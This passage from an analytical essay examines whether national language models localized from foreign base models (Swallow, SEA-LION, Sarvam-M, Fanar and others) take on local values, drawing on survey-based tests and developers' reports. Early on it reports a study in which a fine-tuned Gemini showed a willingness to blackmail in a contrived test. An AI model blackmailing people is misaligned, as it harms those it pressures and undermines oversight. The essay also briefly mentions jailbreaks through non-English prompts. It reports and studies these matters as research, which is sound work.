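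The second link looks weak if half an hour on one processor can produce a change that carries over to new tests. But the search depended on public benchmarks for each failure, and no agreed benchmark measures whether a model honours parents in the way a particular ministry intends. Somebody would have to write one, covering other topics, languages and tasks, before an automated search could optimise for it. The search also targeted failures that nearly all developers want to remove.

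The rest of a national project's fine-tuning data would pose another difficulty. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied odd traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. They traced two of them, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote the training answers. For some sets of prompts, removing the examples did not remove the trait, but having a different model answer the same prompts did.

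A teacher model's tendencies can spread widely through examples that do not visibly contain them. This counts against the idea that broad changes in behaviour need heavy training, since nobody was trying to pass these traits on. It is also a problem for the ministry, because its few thousand answers would share the fine-tuning set with perhaps millions written by a foreign model on every other subject. Engels and Nanda see an advantage, because once a developer has a teacher with the right behaviour, later models can pick it up more easily. The ministry might do best to retrain one model very carefully and use it to write the examples for the rest.

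None of these experiments measures how much capability a model loses when it is trained to apply a contested moral judgment across topics, languages and tasks. This would not be difficult to test. A team could teach three copies of the same base model the ministry's view of family duty. The first would learn it from approved answers about ageing parents, the second from a few million tokens of varied advice that explains the reasons, and the third from several billion tokens of local text chosen for its values, with replay. The team would then ask all three about school essays and jobs far from home, in the national language and in English, and rerun the base model's tests in mathematics, coding and general English. If the second copy applied the ministry's view as widely as the third and kept its scores, deep change would not need heavy training. If only the third applied it that widely,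 deep change would need heavy training, and the drop in the third copy's scores would show how much capability was lost.

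## Do the base model's values survive localization?

Few national developers have trained a model on anything like the ministry's answers about ageing parents. Most add language, knowledge and skills, so any change in the model's judgments is a side effect. If the fourth link in the argument is right, a localized model should answer contested questions much as its base model does. To check this, a tester has to ask both models the same questions. The tester also needs answers from people in the country, to see whether any change moved the model towards local opinion.

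### Putting survey questions to a model

Many tests of a model's values use questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in about 120 countries about topics such as God, family and government. Testers ask the model each multiple-choice question many times, then compare its answers with those of the survey's respondents. The language of the question can affect the model's answers, so *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asked four leading models 101 of the questions in seven of the survey's interview languages.

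Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested Indian models in two ways. One reduces ten survey questions to a position on a map with two axes, from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. The other uses 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans disagree. It measures how similar two sets of answers are, with 1 for identical sets, and then calculates which country a model leans towards:

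lean = (similarity to India − similarity to US) ÷ (1 − similarity of India to US)

A score of −1 is fully American and +1 is fully Indian. If the two countries have a similarity of 0.5 on a question, a model with a similarity of 0.3 to India and 0.6 to the United States scores (0.3 − 0.6) ÷ 0.5, or −0.6.

Moral-judgment sets consist of short everyday scenarios that local people have labelled acceptable or wrong, and a model's score is the share of labels it predicts correctly. Cultural-bias tests check whether a model avoids stereotypes. Testers can also ask local people to rate what a model writes, as *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) did with six models' answers to 1,623 Arabic prompts. On one prompt, an answer that treated family as a purely relative idea was rated 1.33 on average, while one based on the community's shared norms was rated 5.00. The invented ministry would care about this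 difference, which a quiz on Arab customs would not measure.

### What the answers can hide

Models tend to give socially desirable answers to questionnaires, and the format also distorts their responses, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). Agarwal and colleagues tried to average out some of these effects by using ten prompts for the map and shuffling the answer options for the Pew questions. But if a questionnaire predicts behaviour badly, repeating it won't fix that.

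Even for people, questionnaires are a weak guide to judgments in concrete cases. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 924 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore fill in a standard values questionnaire and later rank the values behind their answers to realistic questions. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also varied by topic, with participants ranking conformity above independence on questions of law and justice but well below it on personal life choices. A model could likewise endorse duty to parents on a questionnaire and still advise a user to take a job far from home.

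Many tests also tell the model whom to imitate, such as an average person in India. Like KALAHI, the Filipino culture test, they measure what a model knows about a country rather than the views it expresses by default, and that knowledge may be out of date. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that the advice models gave Japanese users was more traditional than recent Japanese survey answers. If localization made a model sound more traditional, a careless tester could mistake this for closer agreement with the Japanese public.

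A country's "public" is itself a rough target. On the values questionnaire, Yao and colleagues found an average difference of 0.306 between demographic groups within a country, not far below the 0.354 between countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that the World Values Survey's scales are not properly comparable across countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. This problem weakens any claim about how far a model is from India on a map of values. It matters less when comparing a base model with its localized version, since both answer the same questions.

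### An Arabic model that moved away from American answers

In an early before-and-after comparison, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) tested Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant and AceGPT, a version of it trained further on Arabic and English text.

The team paired 303 Egyptian survey respondents with 303 Americans of the same age, sex, class, education and marital status. It described each person to the model, asked 30 questions, and scored how closely the model's answers matched that person's real ones. It left out cases where the paired Egyptian and American had answered alike. The table shows scores out of 100, first for Llama 2 and then for AceGPT.

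| Agreement with | Questions in Arabic | Questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian respondents | 44.7 → 49.5 | 48.0 → 46.2 |
| American respondents | 62.3 → 51.1 | 63.9 → 54.6 |

Averaged over both languages, Llama 2 matched Americans better than Egyptians by 16.8 points, and AceGPT by only 5.0. The gap shrank mainly because AceGPT's match with Americans fell by 10.3 points, while its match with Egyptians rose by only 1.5.

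AceGPT may simply have become worse at playing an assigned person, which would also lower its match with Americans. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, by the stricter measure of exactly matching answers, agreement with Egyptians rose from 24.5% to 29.7%, slightly above AceGPT's 27.7% for Americans.

The table shows a gain with Egyptians only in Arabic, and a small loss in English. A change that disappears when the user switches language is shallow in the sense used here. However, exact matches with Egyptians also rose in English, from 25.6% to 28.8%, but by less than half as much as in Arabic.

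A newer project, *NileChat* (El Mekki, Atou and colleagues, 2025), deliberately put local values into the pretraining text. The team further trained Alibaba's 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on nearly 100 billion words, focusing on Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The text included stories, essays and conversations written from the viewpoints of 1,200 personas based on the answers of real Egyptian and Moroccan survey respondents. El Mekki and colleagues report that the finished model beat other Arabic-capable models of its size on tests that included agreement with local values. Those tests compared whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of the personas. A foreign model, Cohere's Command R+, wrote the persona text, so the respondents' views reached NileChat through another model.

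### Indian models that moved without becoming more Indian

Agarwal and colleagues tested six Indian and six global models. Every global model whose lean they could measure was closer to American than to Indian opinion on the Pew questions. With the questions in English and no mention of India, none of the Indian models showed a statistically significant lean towards India either.

The Indian company Sarvam built Sarvam-M from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Sarvam-M leaned 22% of the way towards American opinion, further than its base model did, and was also further from India on the values map. On these measures, the base model's values did change, but in the wrong direction for an Indian model.

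One of the questions was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. About 53% of Indians called it good, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M gave a 98% probability to "very bad", an answer that only 63% of Americans chose. The model's answer is closer to American than to Indian opinion, but far more one-sided than either. On this question, a government might prefer the model's answer to its public's.

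Three older Indian models were roughly neutral between India and the United States, whereas the global models they were built on leaned towards the United States. Two of them, Airavata and Gajendra, descend from Llama 2, and the third, Aryabhatta, from Google's Gemma. When the whole prompt was in Hindi, Gajendra and Aryabhatta leaned slightly towards India, by 4% and 7%. However, Airavata and Gajendra scored close to chance on questions about both Indian and American etiquette. A model that answers almost at random will also look neutral, so their neutrality may have more to do with low capability than with Indian values.

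These comparisons also have the baseline problem that affects tests of English and mathematics. Agarwal and colleagues used the foreign developers' finished assistants as baselines, although several of the Indian models started from pretrained-only versions. They argue this is fair for cultural knowledge, because assistant training adds little of it. It is less fair for opinions, because fine-tuning can set them within a few steps, as Bhatia and colleagues showed for views on immigration.

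Sarvam-M also lost some knowledge of Indian norms during localization. On scenarios that named only the country, its accuracy on Indian etiquette was 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while its base model scored 61%. For example, Sarvam-M failed to identify passing the salt with the left hand as rude in India, which the base model had identified correctly. A localized model may therefore give some foreign-sounding answers because it lost knowledge during training.

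A writing experiment came closer to measuring Sarvam-M's defaults. Indian participants wrote short essays on their favourite festival, food and public figure, plus an email to their boss, and some of them got suggestions from the model. For food and public figures, 92% of its first suggestions were not Indian. For an essay on India's Independence Day, it proposed a barbecue. The model could name many Indian foods and celebrities, but it usually didn't suggest them first by default. When the prompt said that the user was Indian, every first suggestion was Indian, though the descriptions remained generic.

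### Three versions of a Japanese model

The newest before-and-after figures come from Jinnai, who gave three tests to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Swallow's version of it, and the variant of Swallow that Jinnai had trained to reason in Japanese. The first test has 3,992 everyday moral scenarios from Japan. The second is a similar set from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, which gpt-oss-120b translated into Japanese. The third, Jubaku, tests for Japanese stereotypes. The scores are percentages.

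| Test | Qwen3-8B | Swallow | Japanese-reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese morality | 70.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| English-speaking morality, translated | 72.9 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Jubaku | 92.9 | 97.9 | 85.8 |

Swallow scored 17.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B at predicting Japanese moral judgments, making three-fifths fewer errors. With almost 4,000 scenarios, that gain is about ten times the margin of sampling error. If Swallow had only become better at reading Japanese, its score on the translated scenarios should have risen about as much, because those are in Japanese too, but it rose by only 3.0 points. The other 14.5 points of the 17.5-point gain seem to come from something more specific to Japan.

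This counts against the simple version of the fourth link, because a model that kept its old moral judgments through localization and applied them whenever asked would not have changed its answers this much.

The result is weaker than it looks. As with their English scores, the gap between the 8B Swallow and Alibaba's assistant also reflects different post-training. The table doesn't show how much of the 17.5 points came from Japanese web text and how much from GPT-OSS, Swallow's teacher. The Japanese scenarios may also use more idiomatic language than the translated ones, which would raise Swallow's score without any change in its values. The Japanese scenarios have been public since 2023, so some may have been in the training text.

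The test also can't distinguish knowing a norm from agreeing with it. A foreign student who has lived in Osaka for a year could label most of the scenarios correctly and still disagree with some of the labels. Swallow's score shows that it has learned what Japanese people consider wrong, but not which side it would take if a user asked for advice about moving a parent into a care home.

*JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) is even less a measure of agreement with the Japanese public. Japanese annotators wrote short dialogues, each with one response that relies on a stereotype and one that does not. In one, a student wants to greet a white exchange student, and the biased response assumes that the greeting should be in English. A model that shared this common Japanese assumption would lose points, so a high score can mean disagreeing with part of the public.

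The annotators kept only dialogues that GPT-4o got wrong. Nine models used in Japan, including two older Swallow models, then scored between 13 and 33%, where guessing would give 50%. Jinnai's scores of 86 to 98% are so much higher that the two sets of results are not comparable. Reasoning before answering may help a great deal, or the scoring may have differed. Comparing models within Jinnai's table is still informative.

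The last column shows the scores after Jinnai's narrower training, which was mostly on mathematics, programming and science. All three fell, by 1.6, 3.7 and 12.1 points. Because the model got worse on both moral sets, Jinnai suspects that it lost social judgment in general rather than anything specifically Japanese. It still kept nine-tenths of Swallow's advantage over Qwen on the Japanese scenarios, so what localization had added there was fairly durable. Its ability to avoid stereotypes fell below Qwen's level, although nobody had meant to change it.

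A smaller Japanese study found that localization can also move a model away from local judgments. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used 145 pairs of emails, each containing a learner's email and a native speaker's rewrite of it. Japanese readers rated the learners lower for fluency (by 1.11 points on a five-point scale), competence (0.57) and warmth (0.49). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also had its largest penalty for fluency and its smallest for warmth. Swallow, the version of that model localized for Japanese, was the only one of six models that did not follow this order. The 8B models had the smallest penalties overall, so small changes can alter their order. Few developers would want a model to copy this attitude toward learners more faithfully.

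### A Western lean without a Western base

The best evidence for Korea and Southeast Asia comes from Yao and colleagues, who compared local models with people but not with the base models. They tested GPT-OSS Swallow, LLM-jp-4 (which was trained from scratch), two Korean models (EXAONE and A.X) and a recent SEA-LION model. They also tested 22 versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, each fine-tuned with LoRA on cultural data for one country.

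Local and fine-tuned models, like general models, came closer to the human participants when asked to answer as a member of the culture. They still matched the participants much less closely than random samples of those participants did. Most simulations were also closer to what people thought their compatriots valued than to people's own values. Yao and colleagues describe the local models only as a group, so it is unclear whether LLM-jp-4, which has no foreign base, did better than Swallow, which has one.

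That comparison would be useful because a model's Western lean need not come from a Western base model. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models, although an earlier study it cites had found Chinese models more collectivist than American ones. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Krutrim-2, one of the Indian models with a clear American lean, also seems to have been built by an Indian company from the start. They attribute the lean to pretraining on web text, most of which comes from Western users. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead cites research that found post-training decisive in shaping a model's worldview.

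To trace an answer to the base model, a tester therefore needs questions that the base model answers differently from both the teacher and the public. For Qwen3 Swallow, questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China are obvious candidates.

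## Do developers keep value changes shallow because they fear losing capability?

The developers of Sarvam-M wanted it to have Indian cultural values, yet the finished model leaned towards American opinion. They may have tried to change its values and failed. Another possible explanation, the third link in the argument, is that developers deliberately keep value changes small because larger ones might weaken the model's English, mathematics or coding.

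Benchmark scores can't show why developers left values alone. The best evidence would be a developer's statement that the team wanted to change values more deeply but gave that up to protect capability. The developers of Swallow, SEA-LION, Typhoon, Sarvam-M and Qatar's Fanar have explained many of their choices, and several say they worry about forgetting, but none of the explanations below gives that worry as a reason for leaving values alone. We therefore have to infer the motive from what the teams set out to do, what they gave up for it, and what they did once forgetting became easier to prevent.

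### What the developers say they want

Developers do fear losing capability. The Swallow Project describes GPT-OSS Swallow as an investigation of how to improve a model's Japanese without degrading its dialogue, reasoning and English. Okazaki explains that English web pages make up a fifth of the training text to keep the model from forgetting English. The project's other aims are practical, such as licences with few restrictions and shared recipes and data, and do not include changing the model's moral or political judgments.

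Some of Swallow's funding might have supported such work. Swallow LLM acknowledges support from a NEDO project on AI safety and a programme of Japan's education and science ministry on the transparency and trustworthiness of generative models. Okazaki also lists a grant for red-teaming (adversarial testing) of misaligned language models. Grant titles reveal little about what the funders asked for, but money for safety research was evidently available. Even so, none of the three training stages the team describes is for values.

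AI Singapore's aims do include culture. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, an account of how the team built SEA-LION v4, says the main difficulty in continued pretraining was teaching "new linguistic and cultural nuances without losing pre-existing capabilities". This is the closest any of these teams comes to the third link. But the account says the team addressed the difficulty by carefully mixing old and new text and merging models, not by teaching the model less about the region. The team also ran six English tests on version 4, so the lack of published English scores for recent versions doesn't mean that nobody was checking English performance.

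AI Singapore handles differences in values mainly outside the language model. Mark Pereira, its head of partnerships for AI products, says in GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that some Southeast Asian values may differ from those of global models. He gives this as a reason for SEA-Guard, a separate model that checks for unsafe content. AI Singapore warns that SEA-LION v4.5 itself "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to users.

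A separate filter would suit a developer who feared forgetting, because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It also suits a team that keeps changing its base model. AI Singapore has built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, and one filter can serve them all. Pereira explains the filter as a safety measure, because people get around English safety training by asking for harmful things in other languages. A filter is also a poor tool for deep value change. It could block an answer that insulted elderly parents, but it would not make the model weigh a father's wishes when a user asks about a job in a distant city.

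Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026), of the Thai company SCB 10X, describe a deliberately light post-training method in *Typhoon-S*. They say small national teams lack the computing power, data and staff for complicated preference tuning. Their definition of a sovereign project includes alignment with regional and cultural requirements, which could cover values. In their experiments, however, "sovereign capability" means answering questions about Thai law and general knowledge. They wanted the model to describe Thai law accurately, not to change the opinions it expresses about what the law should be.

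In *Sarvam-M*, Sarvam AI describes post-training a Mistral model with values as an explicit goal. The fine-tuning data was meant to improve the model's skills in Indian languages, coding and mathematics, and to give it a character that emphasizes Indian cultural values. Another language model flagged about 0.5% of the training answers for political and cultural bias, and about 5% of the prompts as needing an answer more relevant to India. If those shares apply to all 3.7 million prompts in the final set, the team replaced about 18,500 answers for bias and 185,000 for relevance.

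The first group was meant to fix biased answers. In one case, a user asked what would have happened if the Democrats had won the 2010 American midterm elections, and the answer recited the Chinese government's principle of non-interference in other countries. Sarvam-M's base model is French, so the bias seems to have come from the model that wrote the answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote many of the Indian-language answers. The second group covered customs, daily life, and local schooling and work. An answer can mention Indian employers and festivals without taking a different view of family duty, so even 185,000 such answers might leave the model's judgments much as they were. The number of cases depended on how many the searches flagged, and Sarvam AI doesn't say that it limited this work to protect the model's other skills.

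Qatar's Fanar has the clearest mandate. The country's communications ministry sponsored the first version, described in *Fanar* (2025). *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives "alignment with national values" as one benefit of building and running the whole system in Qatar, although its language model starts from Google's Gemma 3. The first version got its cultural alignment from fine-tuning. The second adds preference tuning guided by logs from the live service, and a filter, trained on 468,000 labelled prompts and responses, that checks for harmlessness and cultural fit. A separate system handles religious questions.

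### What each explanation predicts

Fear of losing capability is only one possible reason developers keep value changes shallow. The explanations below can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | As forgetting becomes easier to prevent | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing capability | value training deepens | reports of value experiments dropped after benchmark losses |
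| Nobody asks for it | no change | value training only where a government or customer wants it |
| Too little local preference data | no change | value training grows when a team gets such data |
| Computing cost | no change | teams with more computing power do more value training |
| Leaderboards ignore values | no change | value training grows once a values test affects rankings |
| Vendors release only post-trained weights | little change | teams change values more when they can start from a pretrained-only model |

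The first row is the most useful because it contains a prediction about timing. In 2023, Swallow's training lowered every English score. By 2026 its losses were small and uneven, and developers elsewhere could use replay, merging or training on a model's own outputs. If fear of losing capability had been holding developers back, they should have begun to attempt deeper value changes.

### What happened as forgetting became easier to prevent

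The Swallow team used its improved methods to add mathematics, code and reasoning. Unlike its first recipe, its latest one includes a reinforcement-learning stage, but that stage rewards only correct answers to mathematics problems.

The amount of continued pretraining has risen and fallen across SEA-LION versions. Version 3 had 200 billion tokens in 2024, and the Gemma-based version 4 had 500 billion in August 2025, according to Featherless AI's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* (2025). Version 4.5, released in May 2026, had none. AI Singapore made it by merging models and by distillation, which trains a smaller model to match a larger one's predictions. Both the larger model and the base model were Alibaba's, so this training gave SEA-LION little chance to pick up judgments from other sources. Version 4.8 returned to continued pretraining, on a different base.

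*Typhoon-S* comes closest to a direct test. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai trained a small Qwen model on Thai legal questions, combining reinforcement learning with next-word training on legal texts. When the model could also search a library of those texts, its accuracy rose from 46.1% to 78.0%. To check for forgetting, the team tested models from seven variants of the training on general tasks. Their averages ranged from 47.8 to 49.6, compared with 48.1 for the original model. The method therefore taught local material with modest resources and no sign of severe forgetting. For future work, the team proposes earlier training stages, larger experiments, and other languages and cultural contexts, but not using the method to change the model's judgments.

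Fanar is the exception, since its cultural training expanded between 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, its continued pretraining shrank from about a trillion tokens to about 120 billion, so more value training did not require heavier training overall. It is unclear whether the model's values also changed more deeply. Its score on a test of Arab cultural awareness rose from 79.7 to 82.7, but the new model is three times the size of the old one and has a newer base, and a model can score well on such a test by knowing a culture without sharing its values.

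Fanar's developers began cultural fine-tuning in the first version rather than waiting until they could prevent forgetting, so fear of losing capability doesn't seem to explain the timing. They say they cut the amount of pretraining text because they had only 256 processors and little good Arabic text. Their use of logs to guide preference tuning suggests a simpler reason for the timing, which is that the team could see which answers needed correcting once people were using the service.

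The other prediction was that teams would report dropping value experiments after benchmark losses. The record of these five projects contains no such report. Developers do publish other failures, and they usually repair the damage and carry on. *Swallow LLM* reports that the team responded to a drop of more than 20 points in programming by rewriting its code data. When preference tuning made AMALIA, the Portuguese model, worse at mathematics, its developers added preference data for mathematics. If value training had lowered a benchmark score, at least some teams would probably have described a similar repair.

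This lack of reports is weak evidence, though. Researchers rarely write up experiments they abandoned, and a team that is too afraid of losing capability may never run the experiment. The timing is better evidence, but it covers only about two years, and some teams may not have caught up with the newer methods.

### Losses that developers accept

Developers will give up some capability for an aim they care about. Leslie Teo, who leads AI Singapore's work on AI products, refused to buy training data of doubtful origin. "We pay a price... our models will not be as good," Teo said in CDOTrends' *Singapore Wants To Train Its Sea-Lion AI Model Ethically*. The Swallow LLM team says it puts Japanese before English, and it released two models that were worse at English than Alibaba's.

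SCB 10X accepted a larger gap. Its Typhoon-S-8B starts from a version of Qwen3 with 64 billion tokens of extra Thai training. It scored 33.5 in programming, compared with 63.4 for Alibaba's own assistant of the same size, and 71.6 in English mathematics, compared with 81.2. It did better on Thai exams and on looking up answers in Thai. The two models had different post-training, so the gap doesn't measure forgetting. But SCB 10X released the model as a research preview, which a developer unwilling to lose capability would not have done.

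These examples count against fear of capability loss as the main explanation. A team that accepts a 30-point gap in programming for better Thai would presumably accept losing a few points for a closer fit with Thai values, if it wanted that. It might still refuse if it expected a much larger loss. But the amount of capability lost in value training varies greatly with the method, and a worried developer could measure it on a small model in a few hours. AI Singapore already tests its methods on versions of Gemma with 1 and 4 billion parameters before applying them to the 27-billion-parameter version.

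### Cost, data, weights and leaderboards

Computing cost clearly influences the choice of method. Fujii and colleagues chose continued pretraining partly because it is cheaper than starting from scratch. In an interview summarized in SCB 10X's *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025), Teo gave a similar reason for AI Singapore's switch to continued pretraining, and also cited less catastrophic forgetting. This is the clearest case of a developer naming forgetting as a reason for a method. But Teo was comparing continued pretraining with building a model from scratch, not explaining how far to change a model's values.

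Training cost does not explain why a team that can afford continued pretraining would skip value training. GPT-OSS Swallow's continued pretraining used about 400 billion tokens, while the largest set of documents about good behaviour that Anthropic's researchers tried had about 350 million, less than a thousandth as many. Staff time is a more plausible limit, because somebody has to decide which answers are right and check that the model gives them. In 2024, CDOTrends reported that a team of just 20 Singaporeans had built SEA-LION.

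Suitable data is also scarce in many languages. *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla et al.) reports that open post-training datasets often lack cultural grounding and have gaps in task coverage that are especially large for Indian languages. AI Singapore made preference pairs for SEA-LION v4 by having good answers rewritten to be worse. Both answers in each pair probably express the same values, so training on them is unlikely to change a model's opinions.

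The shortage is a good explanation for Lao or Khmer but a poor one for Japanese, because the Japanese moral scenarios that Jinnai used have been public since 2023. There are too few to cover every subject, but they would have been enough for a first experiment. The invented ministry could write the answers itself, so it would have no shortage either, at least on ageing parents.

Vendors make deep change harder when they release only finished assistants. These models already reflect the vendor's judgments, and heavy training can destroy part of what the vendor's post-training added, so a team has good reason to train lightly. With these models, it is hard to separate the effect of developers' fear of losing capability from the effect of the vendor's choice of what to release. AI Singapore, for example, started SEA-LION v4 from Google's finished Gemma 3 assistant.

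The three Qwen3 Swallow models help separate these explanations. The team built two from pretrained-only versions and the third from Alibaba's assistant. If starting from a finished assistant were what kept value changes shallow, the team should have attempted deeper changes in the first two. But it trained all three models in the same three stages, none of which included value training.

Leaderboards give developers little reason to work on values. Swallow LLM introduces GPT-OSS Swallow as the best open model of its size or smaller, and Google DeepMind reports that SEA-LION v4 ranks first in Tamil and Filipino and fourth of 55 models overall on SEA-HELM. A team that changed its model's answers about family duty would gain nothing in either ranking, and it could lose a place if the training lowered another score. Leaderboards may therefore also create some of the fear in the third link, but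 they would lead a team to neglect values even if value training did not reduce capability. Nobody can test this explanation properly until a prominent leaderboard includes a test of values.

### When somebody wants different values

A commercial example from Japan suggests that demand matters more than fear of losing capability. Sakana AI built its Namazu service on Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and tuned it to avoid fewer topics and give less biased answers. The model's score rose from 34.1% to 56.3% on FairPoliticsQA, Sakana AI's own test of whether answers avoid leaning towards any one country's values. Sakana AI says the model kept Kimi's strong performance in mathematics, general knowledge and coding.

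Sakana AI had a reason to reduce the model's foreign political lean and found a way to do it. It measured the change and checked the model's other skills, and nothing in its account suggests that fear of losing those skills held it back. However, the company did its own evaluation, and the score still leaves plenty of room for improvement. It also aimed for neutrality rather than teaching the model Japanese views.

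Most customers and governments seem to want something other than changed values. None of the motives for sovereign AI that Gordon lists concerns a model's moral or political judgments. Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company Votee trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000, told Gordon that governments don't need the most powerful models. If that is right, they would probably accept a small capability loss in return for different values, but they would first have to ask for those values. Teo, quoted by Computer Weekly, wants AI for the region to be open, affordable and locally relevant, and to understand the region's languages, cultures and communities. A model could meet all of those aims and still give the same advice on care homes as a foreign model.

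Lack of demand for value changes fits the record better than fear of losing capability does. Swallow and Typhoon have neither a stated goal for the model's values nor a training stage for them, while Fanar and Sarvam-M have both. AI Singapore discusses regional values mainly in connection with safety, and has put its work on them into a safety filter. Fear of forgetting has clearly influenced these teams' data mixes and methods, but there is little sign that it determines how far they try to change a model's values.

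The best evidence that somebody wanted value training is often that a team did it, so the reasoning risks being circular. The evidence of demand is strongest for Fanar, since a ministry paid for the project and its developers name national values as a purpose. It is weaker for Sakana AI, which says that users had asked for access to the model through their own software and that companies worried about the quality and data handling of open models, but does not say that any customer asked for political neutrality.

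Fear of losing capability could also limit value changes before a project has any stated goals. Suppose an engineer tells the family ministry that a deep change in values would ruin the model's mathematics, and the ministry drops the request. The project's reports would then show no demand for different values, even though the ministry had wanted them and gave them up out of fear. Interviews with the officials who commission these models could reveal such cases, but technical reports and model cards probably never will.
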